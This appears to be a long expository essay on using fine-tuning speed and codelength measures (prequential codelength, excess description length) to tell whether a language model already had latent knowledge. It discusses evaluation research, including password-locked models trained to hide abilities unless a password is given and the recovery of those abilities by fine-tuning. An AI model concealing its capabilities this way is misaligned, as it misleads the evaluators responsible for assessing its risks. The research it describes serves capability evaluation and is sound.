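# Learning speed as evidence of what a language model already knows

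## The inference from fast learning to prior knowledge

A language model's learning speed on a task is the rate at which it improves as it trains on examples of that task. Researchers sometimes use that speed as evidence of what the model knew before the training. If a model fails at a task, trains on a handful of examples and then succeeds, they may conclude that it already had the relevant knowledge and that the training only brought it out. They may be right, but some models learn most things quickly, and such a model can produce the same result without having the knowledge beforehand.

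Pretraining is the first of two broad stages in building a language model. The model processes a very large body of text and learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more probable. These weights store whatever the model learns about chemistry or French verbs. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) estimated from controlled datasets that models store two bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model with one billion parameters could hold about two billion bits.

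Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each example usually pairs an input with a correct output, called the label. The procedure adjusts the model's weights, as in the original training. Prompting changes only the text the model receives, not its weights.

A learning curve plots the model's error or loss on a task against the number of training examples it has seen. Loss is the finer of the two measures because it depends on the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. A model that moves from 51% to 90% confidence in a correct answer lowers its loss, although its count of errors stays the same. Sample efficiency is how few examples a model needs to reach a stated level of performance. Suppose that two models start at 50% on a set of yes-or-no questions, which is chance, and that one reaches 85% after 20 examples while the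 other needs 2,000. The faster model is a hundred times as sample-efficient at the 85% level, though the ratio could be quite different at 95%. (Researchers can also add up the losses along the curve and state the total in bits, as a codelength.)

A model's loss can fall early in training before the model gets any better at the task itself. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes a simplified task in which a model must learn both the format of the answers and their content. There are few possible formats, so the model learns the right one quickly, while the content takes more data. If the examples all read "The answer is X" and the model used to write only "X", its loss will fall steeply at first even if it has learned nothing yet about which X is correct. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens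 that carry the answer.

### What a failed answer leaves open

The inference starts from a model's failure on a task, but a pretrained model can fail at something it already knows how to do. It continues text, and a sensible continuation of a question is not always the answer the examiner wants. Donoway and colleagues give the example of "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses. An examiner who wants a numeral will mark the last two wrong. One training example that ends in a numeral may be enough to correct the model, but that example would not have taught it to add.

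Psychologists drew a similar distinction for people. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) had people study lists of 12 to 48 words from named categories, then tested their recall with or without the category names as cues. People recalled more words with the cues. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that many of the words people had failed to produce were available in memory but not accessible without help.

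The corresponding term for a language model is latent knowledge, which is knowledge encoded in the model's weights that its ordinary answers do not show. Some evidence suggests that models have a good deal of it. According to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), recent research shows that models already have strong abilities after pretraining and that later training adds little. One finding it cites is that models choose nearly the same tokens before and after this later training, and differ mostly in stylistic ones such as discourse markers. But this evidence concerns models with broad pretraining, so it does not settle what a model knows about a subject that its developers left out of the training text.

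### The argument and its disputed step

In one imagined case, a developer wants a model that can help with scientific work but knows very little about human beings, perhaps because such a model would be worse at manipulating them. The developer pretrains it only on scientific text, after removing psychology, economics, history and everything else that describes what people do. Given a short story about a man who finds a wallet on a train, the model cannot predict what he will do next. The developer then fine-tunes it on forty short descriptions of people in various situations, each labeled with which of two things the person did. Afterwards, the model predicts well what people will do in situations it has never seen.

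Someone who concludes that the model knew about people before the fine-tuning is relying on an argument like this:

1. The model failed at the task when prompted.
2. After training on a few examples, it succeeded.
3. So few examples could not have taught it the task.
4. Therefore the knowledge that the task requires was already in the model.

The first two premises report what happened, and the developer can check them. The dispute is about premise 3.

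A rough count seems to support the inference. Forty labels with two possible values each carry at most forty bits, and it is hard to believe that forty bits could contain an understanding of human conduct. The rest must have come from somewhere else, most obviously pretraining. The filter may have missed a great deal, including studies of primate behaviour, acknowledgements, and quarrels between research groups in the correspondence pages of journals. Even the prose of scientific papers records how people reason and try to persuade one another.

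But the count shows only that the model brought something to the task, which need not have been knowledge of people. It could have been a strong general ability to learn. A model trained on millions of scientific papers has had a lot of practice finding regularities in small sets of observations. It might work out from forty cases that people tend to repeat what has rewarded them and avoid what has harmed them, without ever having read a description of a person. In that case, premise 3 is false and the filter worked. The developer cannot use the steep learning curve alone to distinguish this case from one in which the filter failed and the model learned about people from text that slipped through.

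### Elicitation and teaching

Elicitation is fine-tuning or prompting that brings out an ability the model already had. Teaching is fine-tuning that gives the model an ability it lacked. Both definitions depend on the state of the model before fine-tuning, not on how fast it learns. If we called every quick improvement elicitation, which is an easy mistake to make, the inference from fast learning to prior knowledge would be true by definition, and the developer could learn nothing from it about what the weights contained.

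Elicitation should be quick because the examples only have to select a rule that the model can already follow, not build one. Suppose a model can already apply eight different rules to a kind of input, and only one of them is the rule for the task. If each example rules out half of the remaining candidates, three examples are enough to single out the right one. Donoway and colleagues offer a similar account of why minimal fine-tuning can improve performance so much. However, it does not follow that whenever a few examples suffice, they must have selected among abilities the model already had.

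The usual measurements also don't separate the two processes. A model with a latent ability and a model without it can perform the same when they are only prompted, and Donoway and colleagues point out that accuracy and loss can improve with more data in either case.

The risk a model poses depends partly on whether a dangerous ability is latent or absent. *Bits That Count*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level, and that in many cases a single example is enough to reach a large fraction of a model's maximum performance. Somebody with little data and computing power could therefore bring out a latent ability to plan a dangerous laboratory procedure. If the ability were absent, that person would face the harder task of assembling the missing knowledge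 and training the model on it. An evaluator who sees a model fail when prompted and reports that the ability is absent could therefore badly understate the danger.

If the rival explanation is right and a model learns most things from a few examples, then it may also need little training to gain an ability it lacks, provided that someone has the examples. An evaluator who only wants to know how much effort misuse would take may therefore need only the learning curve, whatever explains it. The origin of the ability matters more when the question is what the model can do without further training. The developer in the imagined case wants to know whether the model could already draw on an understanding of the people who would read its output before it had seen any of the forty descriptions.

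### Savings in human memory

The idea that speed of learning can reveal hidden knowledge comes from the experimental study of human memory. In 1885 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory*, asked his readers to imagine a poem that someone has learned by heart and then, half a year later, completely forgotten. Relearning it takes less time than learning it did at first, and less time than learning a similar new poem of the same length would take now. The comparison with the new poem guards against the possibility that the person has become better at memorising poems in general.

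Ebbinghaus measured the effect on himself. He memorised series of 13 nonsense syllables, usually eight series in a sitting, until he could recite each series twice without error, and he relearned them to the same standard after an interval. His measure, which he called the saving, was the time that he saved in relearning as a percentage of the original learning time:

saving = 100 × (first learning time − relearning time) ÷ first learning time

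Ebbinghaus calculated the saving as a percentage of the original learning time, excluding the time that the recitations took. The saving was 58.2% after about twenty minutes, 33.7% after a day and 21.1% after 31 days. In a different set of tests, he read series of 16 syllables only 8 or 16 times. The next day he did not recognise them, but he still learned them faster than new ones. Six unfamiliar series took him 1,270 seconds on average, compared with 1,167 seconds for six he had read 8 times and 1,078 seconds for six he had read 16 times. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, obtained a similar forgetting curve, again from a single subject, who spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists.

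Larger experiments came later. In 1978 the psychologist T. O. Nelson reported savings for items that people could neither recall nor recognise. *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures* (Groninger and Groninger, 1980) extended his work with 35 students, who each learned 20 pairs of a two-digit number and a common noun, such as 17 and QUEEN. Two, three or four weeks later, they took a recall test and then a recognition test. Of the pairs a student failed on both tests, the experimenters kept about half unchanged and shuffled the numbers and nouns of the rest to make new pairs. The student then studied everything once more. On the next recall test, which allowed eight seconds per item, students produced the right noun for 38.3% of the unchanged pairs and 25.3% of the shuffled ones.

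The old and shuffled pairs drew on the same pool of forgotten items, so familiarity with the words cannot explain the gap between them. Nor can a general talent for learning, because the same students learned both kinds of pair in the same session. The remaining explanation is that the association between a particular number and a particular noun had survived in some form, although neither test could detect it. The students also learned a quarter of the shuffled pairs from a single exposure, with no earlier association to revive. If Groninger and Groninger had tested only the old pairs, they could not have said how much of the 38.3% was memory and how much was ordinary quick learning.

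General improvement does occur in studies of this kind. *Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) describes a man who spent 74 hours in 1998 and 1999 searching displays for certain unfamiliar shapes. When he resumed after 22 years, he performed at about the level of his twelfth session and soon approached his old best. He then trained on a new set of shapes, which he had to learn afresh, but he still did better than he had as a beginner. Maxcey and colleagues attribute that smaller benefit to "learning to learn".

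The analogy with language models is imperfect. Groninger and Groninger had watched their students learn that 17 went with QUEEN, so the only open question was whether anything remained of that learning. In the imagined case of the scientific model, the developer is trying to find out whether the model ever learned about people at all. The developer also has no equivalent of the shuffled pairs, so can't measure how fast the model would have learned with no knowledge to revive.

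### Three views and four questions

One view of the developer's result is that the model learned quickly because it already had an understanding of people, which the filter had failed to keep out and the forty descriptions brought out. Another is that the model is a good general learner and could have learned an equally unfamiliar subject just as quickly. A third is that knowledge and ease of learning cannot be separated, because a model that needs only forty examples to learn a subject already knows it to some degree.

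These views differ on four questions. What could a model have learned from the training examples alone? How fast would a similar model have learned if it had certainly never had the knowledge? Would slow learning have shown that the model lacked the knowledge? Does the way the fine-tuned model generalises provide further evidence, for instance whether it now correctly predicts kinds of human behaviour that none of the forty descriptions covered?

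## Measuring learning speed in bits

Sample efficiency depends on the performance level the researcher picks. Adding up the losses along the whole learning curve avoids this choice. The total is the number of bits one person would have to send another to convey all the correct labels, if both started with the inputs and the same model. A fast learner soon predicts the labels well, so each later label takes few bits to send.

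### Loss as a codelength

Suppose that Alice has a list of multiple-choice questions with their correct answers, and Bob has only the questions. Each question has four options, and Alice wants to send Bob the answers in as few binary digits as she can. If neither of them has any idea which answers are likely, she needs two digits for each: 00 for A, 01 for B, and so on. But suppose they both have a model that gives A a probability of 1/2 on some question, B 1/4, and C and D 1/8 each. They can then agree to write A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111. An answer with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, an answer with a probability of 1/4 takes two, and an answer with a probability of 1/8 takes three. In general:

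codelength of an answer = −log₂ (probability that the model gave to it)

Alice cannot make every codeword short. Once she has used 0 for A, no other codeword can begin with 0, or Bob could not tell where one answer stops and the next starts. Short codewords are therefore limited, just as high probabilities are. The exact limit is known as Kraft's inequality (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*). If no codeword is the start of another, the sum of 2^(−length) over all codewords is at most 1. Conversely, any probability distribution gives a code whose lengths match the formula to within one bit.

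Most probabilities are not neat powers of 1/2. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.87 has a codelength of 0.2 bits on it, and no message is a fifth of a bit long. But Alice can encode a long run of answers together, and then the rounding adds at most one bit to the whole message, as Blier and Ollivier (2018) note in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. The length of the message is thus the sum of −log₂ p over all the answers. That sum is also the loss that developers normally train a language model to minimise, so a fall in loss is a saving in bits. (Many programs report loss in natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.)

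Alice can always ignore the model and treat all K options as equally likely, which takes log₂ K bits per label. Using the model takes fewer bits if it predicts better than this, but it can take many more if the model is confident and wrong. For example, if the model gave the correct answer a probability of 1%, encoding that answer takes 6.6 bits, more than three times the 2 bits needed when four options are treated as equally likely.

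### Sending the labels without sending the model

All this assumes that Bob already has the model. If Alice trained it on the labels, he does not have it, and the total must include the bits needed to send it to him. Otherwise she could use a model that stored every answer, and the labels would seem to take no bits to send.

She could send the model's parameters first and the labels afterwards. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, trace this two-part code to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen. That paper introduced the minimum description length principle, which says that the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of them. In its plain form, the two-part code is far too long to be useful for neural networks. Blier and Ollivier calculate that a network with one million 32-bit parameters would take 32 million bits to send. That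 is about 200 times as many bits as it takes to send the labels for all 50,000 training images in CIFAR10 while treating its ten classes as equally likely.

Rissanen and the statistician A. P. Dawid each published a way round the problem in 1984. The name of the method, prequential coding, is short for "predictive sequential", and it works like this:

1. Alice and Bob start with identical copies of an untrained or partly trained model. They agree on every detail of the training procedure, including its random choices.
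2. Alice encodes the first label with the probabilities that this initial model gives, and Bob decodes it with his copy.
3. Both train their copies on the first example in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical.
4. Alice encodes the second label with the updated model, they both train again, and they continue until Bob has every label.

The prequential codelength is the total cost:

prequential codelength = −log₂ p₀(y₁|x₁) − log₂ p₁(y₂|x₂) − … − log₂ pₙ₋₁(yₙ|xₙ)

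Here x₁ is the first input, y₁ is its correct label, and p₁ is the model after it has trained on one example. Bob ends up with the trained model as well as the labels, even though Alice never sends any weights, because he repeats each step of her training. If she trains on the same examples several more times, he can do the same without another message.

The model predicts each label before training on it, so it can shorten the code only by learning something from earlier examples that helps it predict later ones, not by memorising labels.

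For a coin, Grünwald and Roos suggest predicting heads with a probability of (heads so far + ½) ÷ (tosses so far + 1). If the coin lands heads four times in a row, the successive predictions are 0.5, 0.75, 0.83 and 0.875. The codelengths of the four tosses are 1, 0.42, 0.26 and 0.19 bits, or 1.87 bits in all, compared with 4 bits if every prediction were 0.5. Without the added ½ and 1, the formula would give tails a probability of zero after a single head, and the first tail would then have an infinite codelength.

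According to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), an exact calculation would require retraining a neural network from scratch for every new example. Researchers therefore usually encode the labels in blocks and retrain between blocks. Blier and Ollivier did this for CIFAR10 and for MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Encoding the MNIST labels by uniform guessing would take 199,000 bits. The prequential code took 4,100, about 2% as many, with a network that classified 99.5% of new digits correctly. On CIFAR10, the code took 45,300 bits instead of 166,000. Another method, which encodes the network's weights at deliberately low precision, needed 22,200 bits for MNIST and 89,000 for CIFAR10.

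Those networks were trained from scratch, whereas a fine-tuned language model starts from its pretrained weights. Donoway and colleagues let Alice and Bob share the pretrained model and update it after each batch of examples. The prequential codelength is then the sum of the losses in the first pass through the data, which any training program can log. This differs somewhat from the quantity Blier and Ollivier measured, because a network retrained fully on all the labels so far may learn more from them than one that sees each label once.

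Bob already has the pretrained weights, so they don't count toward the length of the code, and prior knowledge of a subject makes the code shorter. But a model that learns more from each batch also gives a shorter code, and we can't tell from the total length how much of the reduction came from each source.

### Probes and arbitrary labels

Researchers began using codelength to study language models because probe accuracy had proved a poor guide to what the models encode. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal states. To test whether a model represents parts of speech, for example, researchers would run sentences through it, record its internal state at each word, and train a probe to predict from that state whether the word was a noun, a verb or something else. If the probe was accurate, they concluded that the model encoded parts of speech.

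However, a capable probe might learn the labels itself, with little help from the model, and fast fine-tuning is ambiguous in the same way. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for whether a probe does this. Their control task assigns each distinct word a random part of speech that it keeps wherever it occurs, so "table" might always be labeled an adverb. The language model cannot have learned these assignments in training, so Hewitt and Liang reasoned that a probe that reproduces them must have learned them itself. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On parts of speech, simple linear probes were more selective than larger probes of similar accuracy.

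Researchers who used selectivity still had to find a probe of the right size. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, kept a large probe known for its low selectivity and measured codelength instead. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, using about 950,000 words of text with 45 possible tags. They trained the probe on growing portions of the data, from 0.1% up to the whole, and each time used it to encode the next portion.

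| Layer of ELMo | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173,000 bits | 302,000 bits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96,000 bits | 515,000 bits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115,000 bits | 717,000 bits |

At layer 0, the probe predicted the random tags more accurately than the real part-of-speech tags. Layer 0 represents a word the same way wherever it occurs, which is enough to predict its random tag, but the real tag of a word like "love" depends on the sentence. Codelength gives the opposite and more sensible ranking, because the probe could not predict a word's random tag until it had been trained on that word, so every new word added to the codelength.

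Codelength was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probes of different sizes and shapes on layer 0. Accuracy was higher for the random tags with eight of the probes, while codelength was shorter for the real tags with all ten. Changing the random seed reversed the accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2, but their codelengths stayed well apart.

They also compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights everywhere above layer 0. On a larger set of words, a probe of the copy's first layer reached 95.7% accuracy on parts of speech, compared with 97.8% for the trained model. The codelength was 294,000 bits for the copy and 192,000 bits for the trained model, so it was about 50% longer for the copy, although accuracy differed by only about two percentage points.

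Other researchers doubted that random tags are a fair control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, a 2020 critique of the method, agrees that a control is needed but notes that the best possible solver of the control task would only memorise tags, and would guess the most common tag for any word it had not seen. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's standard it was the least selective probe in the paper, though the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a model's internal states can hold nothing that helps with a random task. This doubt seems justified, because a state that identifies the word helps with any task that assigns tags to words.

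Random labels contain no rule, so no learner could learn them quickly. A model that learns real labels much faster than random ones has found a regularity in the real ones, but it may have known that regularity beforehand or discovered it quickly. The shuffled pairs in Groninger and Groninger's memory experiment were a stronger control because they were just as learnable as the old pairs.

Researchers still use control tasks, and newer ones target the particular shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to distinguish internal states that succeed from those that fail when copied into another run of a model. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising their position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the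 same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels scored higher than this control by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Surplus description length

A prequential codelength depends on how many labels are sent, and the ranking of two learners can change with that number. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an artificial task. The input is a string of d binary digits. The label is 1 if a hidden subset of those digits contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. One learner sees the raw string. Another sees only a copy of the label that has been flipped in some fraction of cases.

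Suppose that d is 100 and that a tenth of the labels are flipped. The learner with the flipped labels is right 90% of the time from the start and never improves, so it needs about 0.47 bits per example if it knows the error rate. The learner with the raw strings can only guess at first, but after 100 independent examples it can work out the hidden selection by algebra. It needs 100 bits up to that point and no more bits for later labels. The flipped labels give the shorter code on a set of 150 examples, and the raw strings do on a set of 300. The order changes at a little over 210 examples, so it depends much more on the size of the set than on the learners.

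Whitney and colleagues proposed two measures that do not depend on the size of the dataset. Both treat a task as solved when the average loss on new examples is below a tolerance ε (epsilon). The ε sample complexity is the number of training examples that a learner needs to reach that loss. It defines sample efficiency precisely, but it ignores everything about the loss curve except the point where it crosses ε.

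Surplus description length uses the whole curve. In its basic form, it compares the learner's codelength with that of a perfect predictor over an endless stream of examples:

surplus description length = sum over all examples of (expected loss at that example − unavoidable loss)

The unavoidable loss is the uncertainty about a label that remains even when the input is fully known. For example, if some labels are wrong at random, no predictor can bring its loss to zero. If we didn't subtract the unavoidable loss, the total would grow forever on any task with such noise. In the strings example, the unavoidable loss is zero, so the surplus is 100 bits for the learner with the raw strings and infinite for the other, which keeps making mistakes that a better-informed predictor would avoid.

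The unavoidable part of a loss is usually unknown. Whitney and colleagues call it intractable to estimate, so in practice they count the loss above the tolerance ε. Setting a tolerance also helps avoid ranking learners too early. Accuracy and plain codelength always put one learner ahead, even when neither has seen enough examples to solve the task.

### Excess description length

Fine-tuning data are often scarce, and a developer with forty descriptions has no endless stream to add up. Donoway and colleagues therefore replace the unavoidable loss with the loss that the final model actually reaches on held-out test examples. If n is the number of training examples:

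EDL = prequential codelength − n × final test loss

Excess description length (EDL) is the prequential codelength minus n times the final test loss. The codelength is the number of bits Alice used to send the n labels while the model was still learning, and the final test loss is the average number of bits each further label would take now that it has learned. EDL is therefore the part of her message that went into improving the model's predictions of new examples. On a graph, it is the area between the learning curve and the model's final loss. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* uses much the same area to estimate the description length of what a model has learned.

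Anyone with the log of the first pass and a test set can compute EDL for a dataset of any size, whereas computing surplus description length requires knowing the best loss achievable in principle. The final model cannot do better than that loss, so EDL is at most as large as the surplus. If the model stops short of what it could have learned, EDL leaves out the gap between the model's final loss and the best achievable loss.

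A measure of what a model absorbed should not be negative. Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected value of EDL is at least zero if no training step raises the model's expected loss on new data, averaged over the random choices in the step. They call this condition population monotonicity. Each training example is new to the model when its loss is counted, so its expected loss equals the model's average loss on new data at that moment. If no step raises that average, it is lowest at the end of training. Each term in the EDL sum is the loss on one example minus the loss at the end, so no term is negative in expectation.

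The condition can fail if the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, is too large, or if the model trains on the same examples so often that it memorises them. Suppose a model averages 1.1 bits per label on its first pass through 100 examples, then keeps training until its test loss has risen to 1.3. Its EDL is 110 − 130 = −20 bits, because the extra training made its predictions worse. Even when training goes well, a single measurement of EDL may fall slightly below zero because the test set is only a sample.

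EDL should be about zero when the labels are random. With four equally likely labels, the best possible prediction gives each a probability of 1/4, which takes 2 bits per label. A model that predicts this way uses 200 bits for 100 labels on the first pass, and would use 200 bits for 100 new ones. If it later memorises the training labels, the first total doesn't change, because only the first pass counts, and the test loss doesn't fall. Researchers can therefore use random labels to check their measurements, and Donoway and colleagues report that EDL fell to near zero when they shuffled the labels. The result assumes that the model's initial predictions aren't too confident. A model that starts out confident in wrong labels uses more than 2 bits per label until it learns to spread its probability more evenly, and EDL counts that improvement even though there was nothing else to learn.

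Yang and colleagues object that EDL relies on a test set. They instead subtract the final model's loss on its own training labels, and call the result prequential regret. The two measures give very different results when the labels are random. A network that has memorised 100 random four-way labels has a training loss near zero, so its regret is nearly 200 bits while its EDL is about zero. Across 540 image classifiers, they found that regret correlated at 0.92 with the gap between a network's performance on its training images and on new ones. Regret therefore seems a good indicator of how much a network has stored about its particular examples. EDL is better suited to estimating how much of a general rule the labels conveyed.

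A single label with two possible values can add more than one bit to EDL. Suppose a model gives equal probability to eight rules, of which seven predict "no" for some input and one predicts "yes". It then gives "yes" a probability of 1/8. If the label is "yes", encoding it takes three bits, and the label identifies the correct rule. Such labels are rare under the model's probabilities, and the average code length it predicts is below one bit. But in a set of forty examples, one or two of them could make up a good part of the total.

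### A worked example

Suppose two models train on the same four-way task with 100 examples. Model A learns the task after 5 examples and model B after 60. Each model's loss is 2 bits per label before it learns the task and 0.2 bits afterward, so both have a final test loss of 0.2 bits. Real learning curves are smoother, but the losses add up the same way.

- Model A pays 5 × 2 + 95 × 0.2 = 29 bits for the labels. Subtracting 100 × 0.2 = 20 bits leaves an EDL of 9 bits.
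- Model B pays 60 × 2 + 40 × 0.2 = 128 bits, and the same subtraction leaves an EDL of 108 bits.

Guessing would take 200 bits. Both models finish at the same level, so a final test would not distinguish them, but B needed twelve times as much information from the labels as A. With a tolerance of 0.2 bits, the ε sample complexities are 5 examples for A and 60 for B, which is also a twelvefold difference because both curves have the same shape.

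Now vary the number of examples and leave everything else as it was.

| Examples | A: codelength | A: EDL | B: codelength | B: EDL | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 17 bits | 9 bits | 80 bits | 0 bits | 80 bits |
| 100 | 29 bits | 9 bits | 128 bits | 108 bits | 200 bits |
| 1,000 | 209 bits | 9 bits | 308 bits | 108 bits | 2,000 bits |

With 1,000 examples, B's codelength is only about 1.5 times A's, because most of the bits in both come from residual errors. EDL subtracts those bits and stays constant once a model has learned the task. With 40 examples, however, B has learned nothing yet. Its final loss is still 2 bits, the same as its earlier losses, so there is no difference to add up and its EDL is lower than A's.

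These figures don't show whether A was faster because it already knew the task or because it worked the task out from five examples.

### What the measures depend on

The same model can have a different EDL under a different training procedure. Donoway and colleagues prove this with two learning rates, one a tenth of the other. They consider this dependence a merit because procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to measure what a model knew before fine-tuning. If a lower learning rate made model A take 50 examples instead of 5, its EDL would be 90 bits instead of 9, even though its prior knowledge would be the same. Donoway and colleagues sensibly recommend holding the procedure fixed when comparing models, although a learning rate that suits one model may be a poor choice for another.

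The order of the examples also affects the measured codelength. If the researcher shuffles them, the expected codelength is the same for every order, but the result of any one run is partly luck. Donoway and colleagues estimate that the random error in EDL per example is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. Whitney and colleagues also warn that codelengths vary considerably on small datasets. The stability that Voita and Titov found with about 950,000 labels therefore doesn't show that a fine-tuning run on forty examples would be stable. A researcher with so few examples would do better to repeat the run in many different orders and report the spread.

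EDL includes the bits a model needs to learn the format of the answers, unless the researcher scores only the answer itself. Donoway and colleagues also suggest teaching the format separately beforehand, for instance by showing a few examples in the prompt. But those examples may also teach the model something about the task, which is a problem when the aim is to measure prior knowledge.

EDL weights each thing learned by how often it comes up in the test. If fine-tuning taught a model how people behave at funerals, and funerals made up 2% of the test descriptions, predicting each one with one bit less loss would lower the average loss by only 0.02 bits. An important but rarely tested ability could therefore add almost nothing to the EDL. EDL also doesn't show how the predictions improved. A model that learned a quirk in the wording of the descriptions could have the same EDL as one that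 learned something about people.

A low EDL is a sign of prior knowledge only when the loss also falls a lot, because then a few bits from the labels made a big difference. After 40 examples, models A and B both have a low EDL, at 9 bits and 0 bits, but A's loss fell from 2 bits to 0.2 and B's did not change. Random labels would also give an EDL of about zero, as would a model that already performed the task perfectly before fine-tuning. Researchers can separate these cases by reporting the loss before and after training alongside the EDL.

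## The view that fast learning exposes existing knowledge

According to the first of the three views, a model that reaches a low loss after taking only a few bits from its training labels, as model A did, most likely gained the knowledge during pretraining. Experiments support this view. Researchers have deliberately hidden abilities in models and then measured how little training was needed to restore them.

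### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known version of the view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in their 2023 paper on a model called LIMA. Alignment here means training a pretrained model to follow instructions and answer users helpfully. The hypothesis is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which formats to use with people. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026), the main evidence is that 1,000 examples were enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions well.

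Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) reasoned that if a model already had the knowledge, a few examples should bring it to its best performance. They found that many tasks took much more training. This is a fair objection to the claim that pretraining supplies almost everything. It is a weaker objection to inferring existing knowledge from fast learning, because a model that gets most of the way to its best performance on a few examples may have had most of the ability beforehand and learned the rest from later ones.

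A more basic difficulty is that nobody had independent evidence of what the pretrained model knew. The result from 1,000 examples supports the hypothesis only if fast learning is a sign of prior knowledge, so it can't also test that assumption. To test it, researchers need a model known to have an ability it doesn't show.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built password-locked models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They define a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform the task well. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't itself supply the ability. If the task is to translate single French words into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not. Under this definition, a model can have an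 ability that is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that works.

For programming problems, they proceeded like this:

1. They fine-tuned a capable model with 7 billion parameters, Deepseek-7B-Coder, on solutions written by GPT-4. This gave them a strong model.
2. They fine-tuned a much smaller model, Pythia-1B, to imitate the strong model's answers, which it did badly. This gave them a weak model.
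3. They trained another copy of Deepseek-7B-Coder on the answers of both. If the prompt contained a password, the copy had to answer like the strong model, and otherwise like the weak one.
4. They then fine-tuned this locked model on good solutions to a separate set of problems, without the password, and measured how much of its hidden performance returned.

The locked model's score with the password shows that the ability is in its weights, and provides a ceiling for measuring recovery. Greenblatt and colleagues used 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, 3,726 pieces of faulty code for the model to criticise, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects. They used a fifth task, with artificial functions, to check the method.

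On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than 4. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full solution is more informative than the letter of a correct option, and harder to memorise. The difference is also smaller in bits than in examples. Each answer to a four-option question contains two bits, so 300 answers contain only 600 bits, and one long solution might contain as many.

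The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked model stayed below its ceiling no matter how many it trained on. Demonstrations from one subject usually restored performance in others. This worked even between mathematics and programming, in a model that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked on both.

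These results fit the idea that the examples select an ability the model already has. The locked model has learned two ways of answering and a rule for choosing between them. A good answer without the password contradicts the rule. To fit such an answer, the model could relearn how to program or use its better way of answering everywhere, and the second change is far smaller. The lock may also be weak. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's own answers, which should have taught them nothing, performance rose slightly on two of the four main tasks.

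Abilities that nobody hid on purpose may be harder to bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to perform well whenever the password appeared, which may have made the hidden ability unusually prominent. They had also added the lock only after the models were trained. To test whether this timing mattered, they trained small models from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions to four numbers. Some had the lock throughout training, while others acquired it afterwards. Those locked throughout needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent, though still only a small number of demonstrations. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, also hid abilities behind passwords, using a new training method, and found that fine-tuning recovered them better than prompting did.

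A hidden ability often comes out quickly, at least under these conditions. The developer with the forty descriptions needs the reverse to be true, that an ability that comes out quickly was usually there before. Greenblatt and colleagues trained one model that lacked the ability, Pythia-1B, though for another purpose. It trained on the strong model's answers to about 1,250 mathematics problems, a tenth of the total, and remained very bad at mathematics, whereas a handful of demonstrations restored the locked model's ability. But Pythia-1B is small and probably learns most things slowly, so this result is weak evidence about how quickly a capable model would learn a subject it doesn't know.

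### Very small changes to the weights

If an ability is already in the weights, a tiny adjustment might be enough to bring it out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. Across several kinds of task and families of models, the share of the gap recovered followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained parameters increased.

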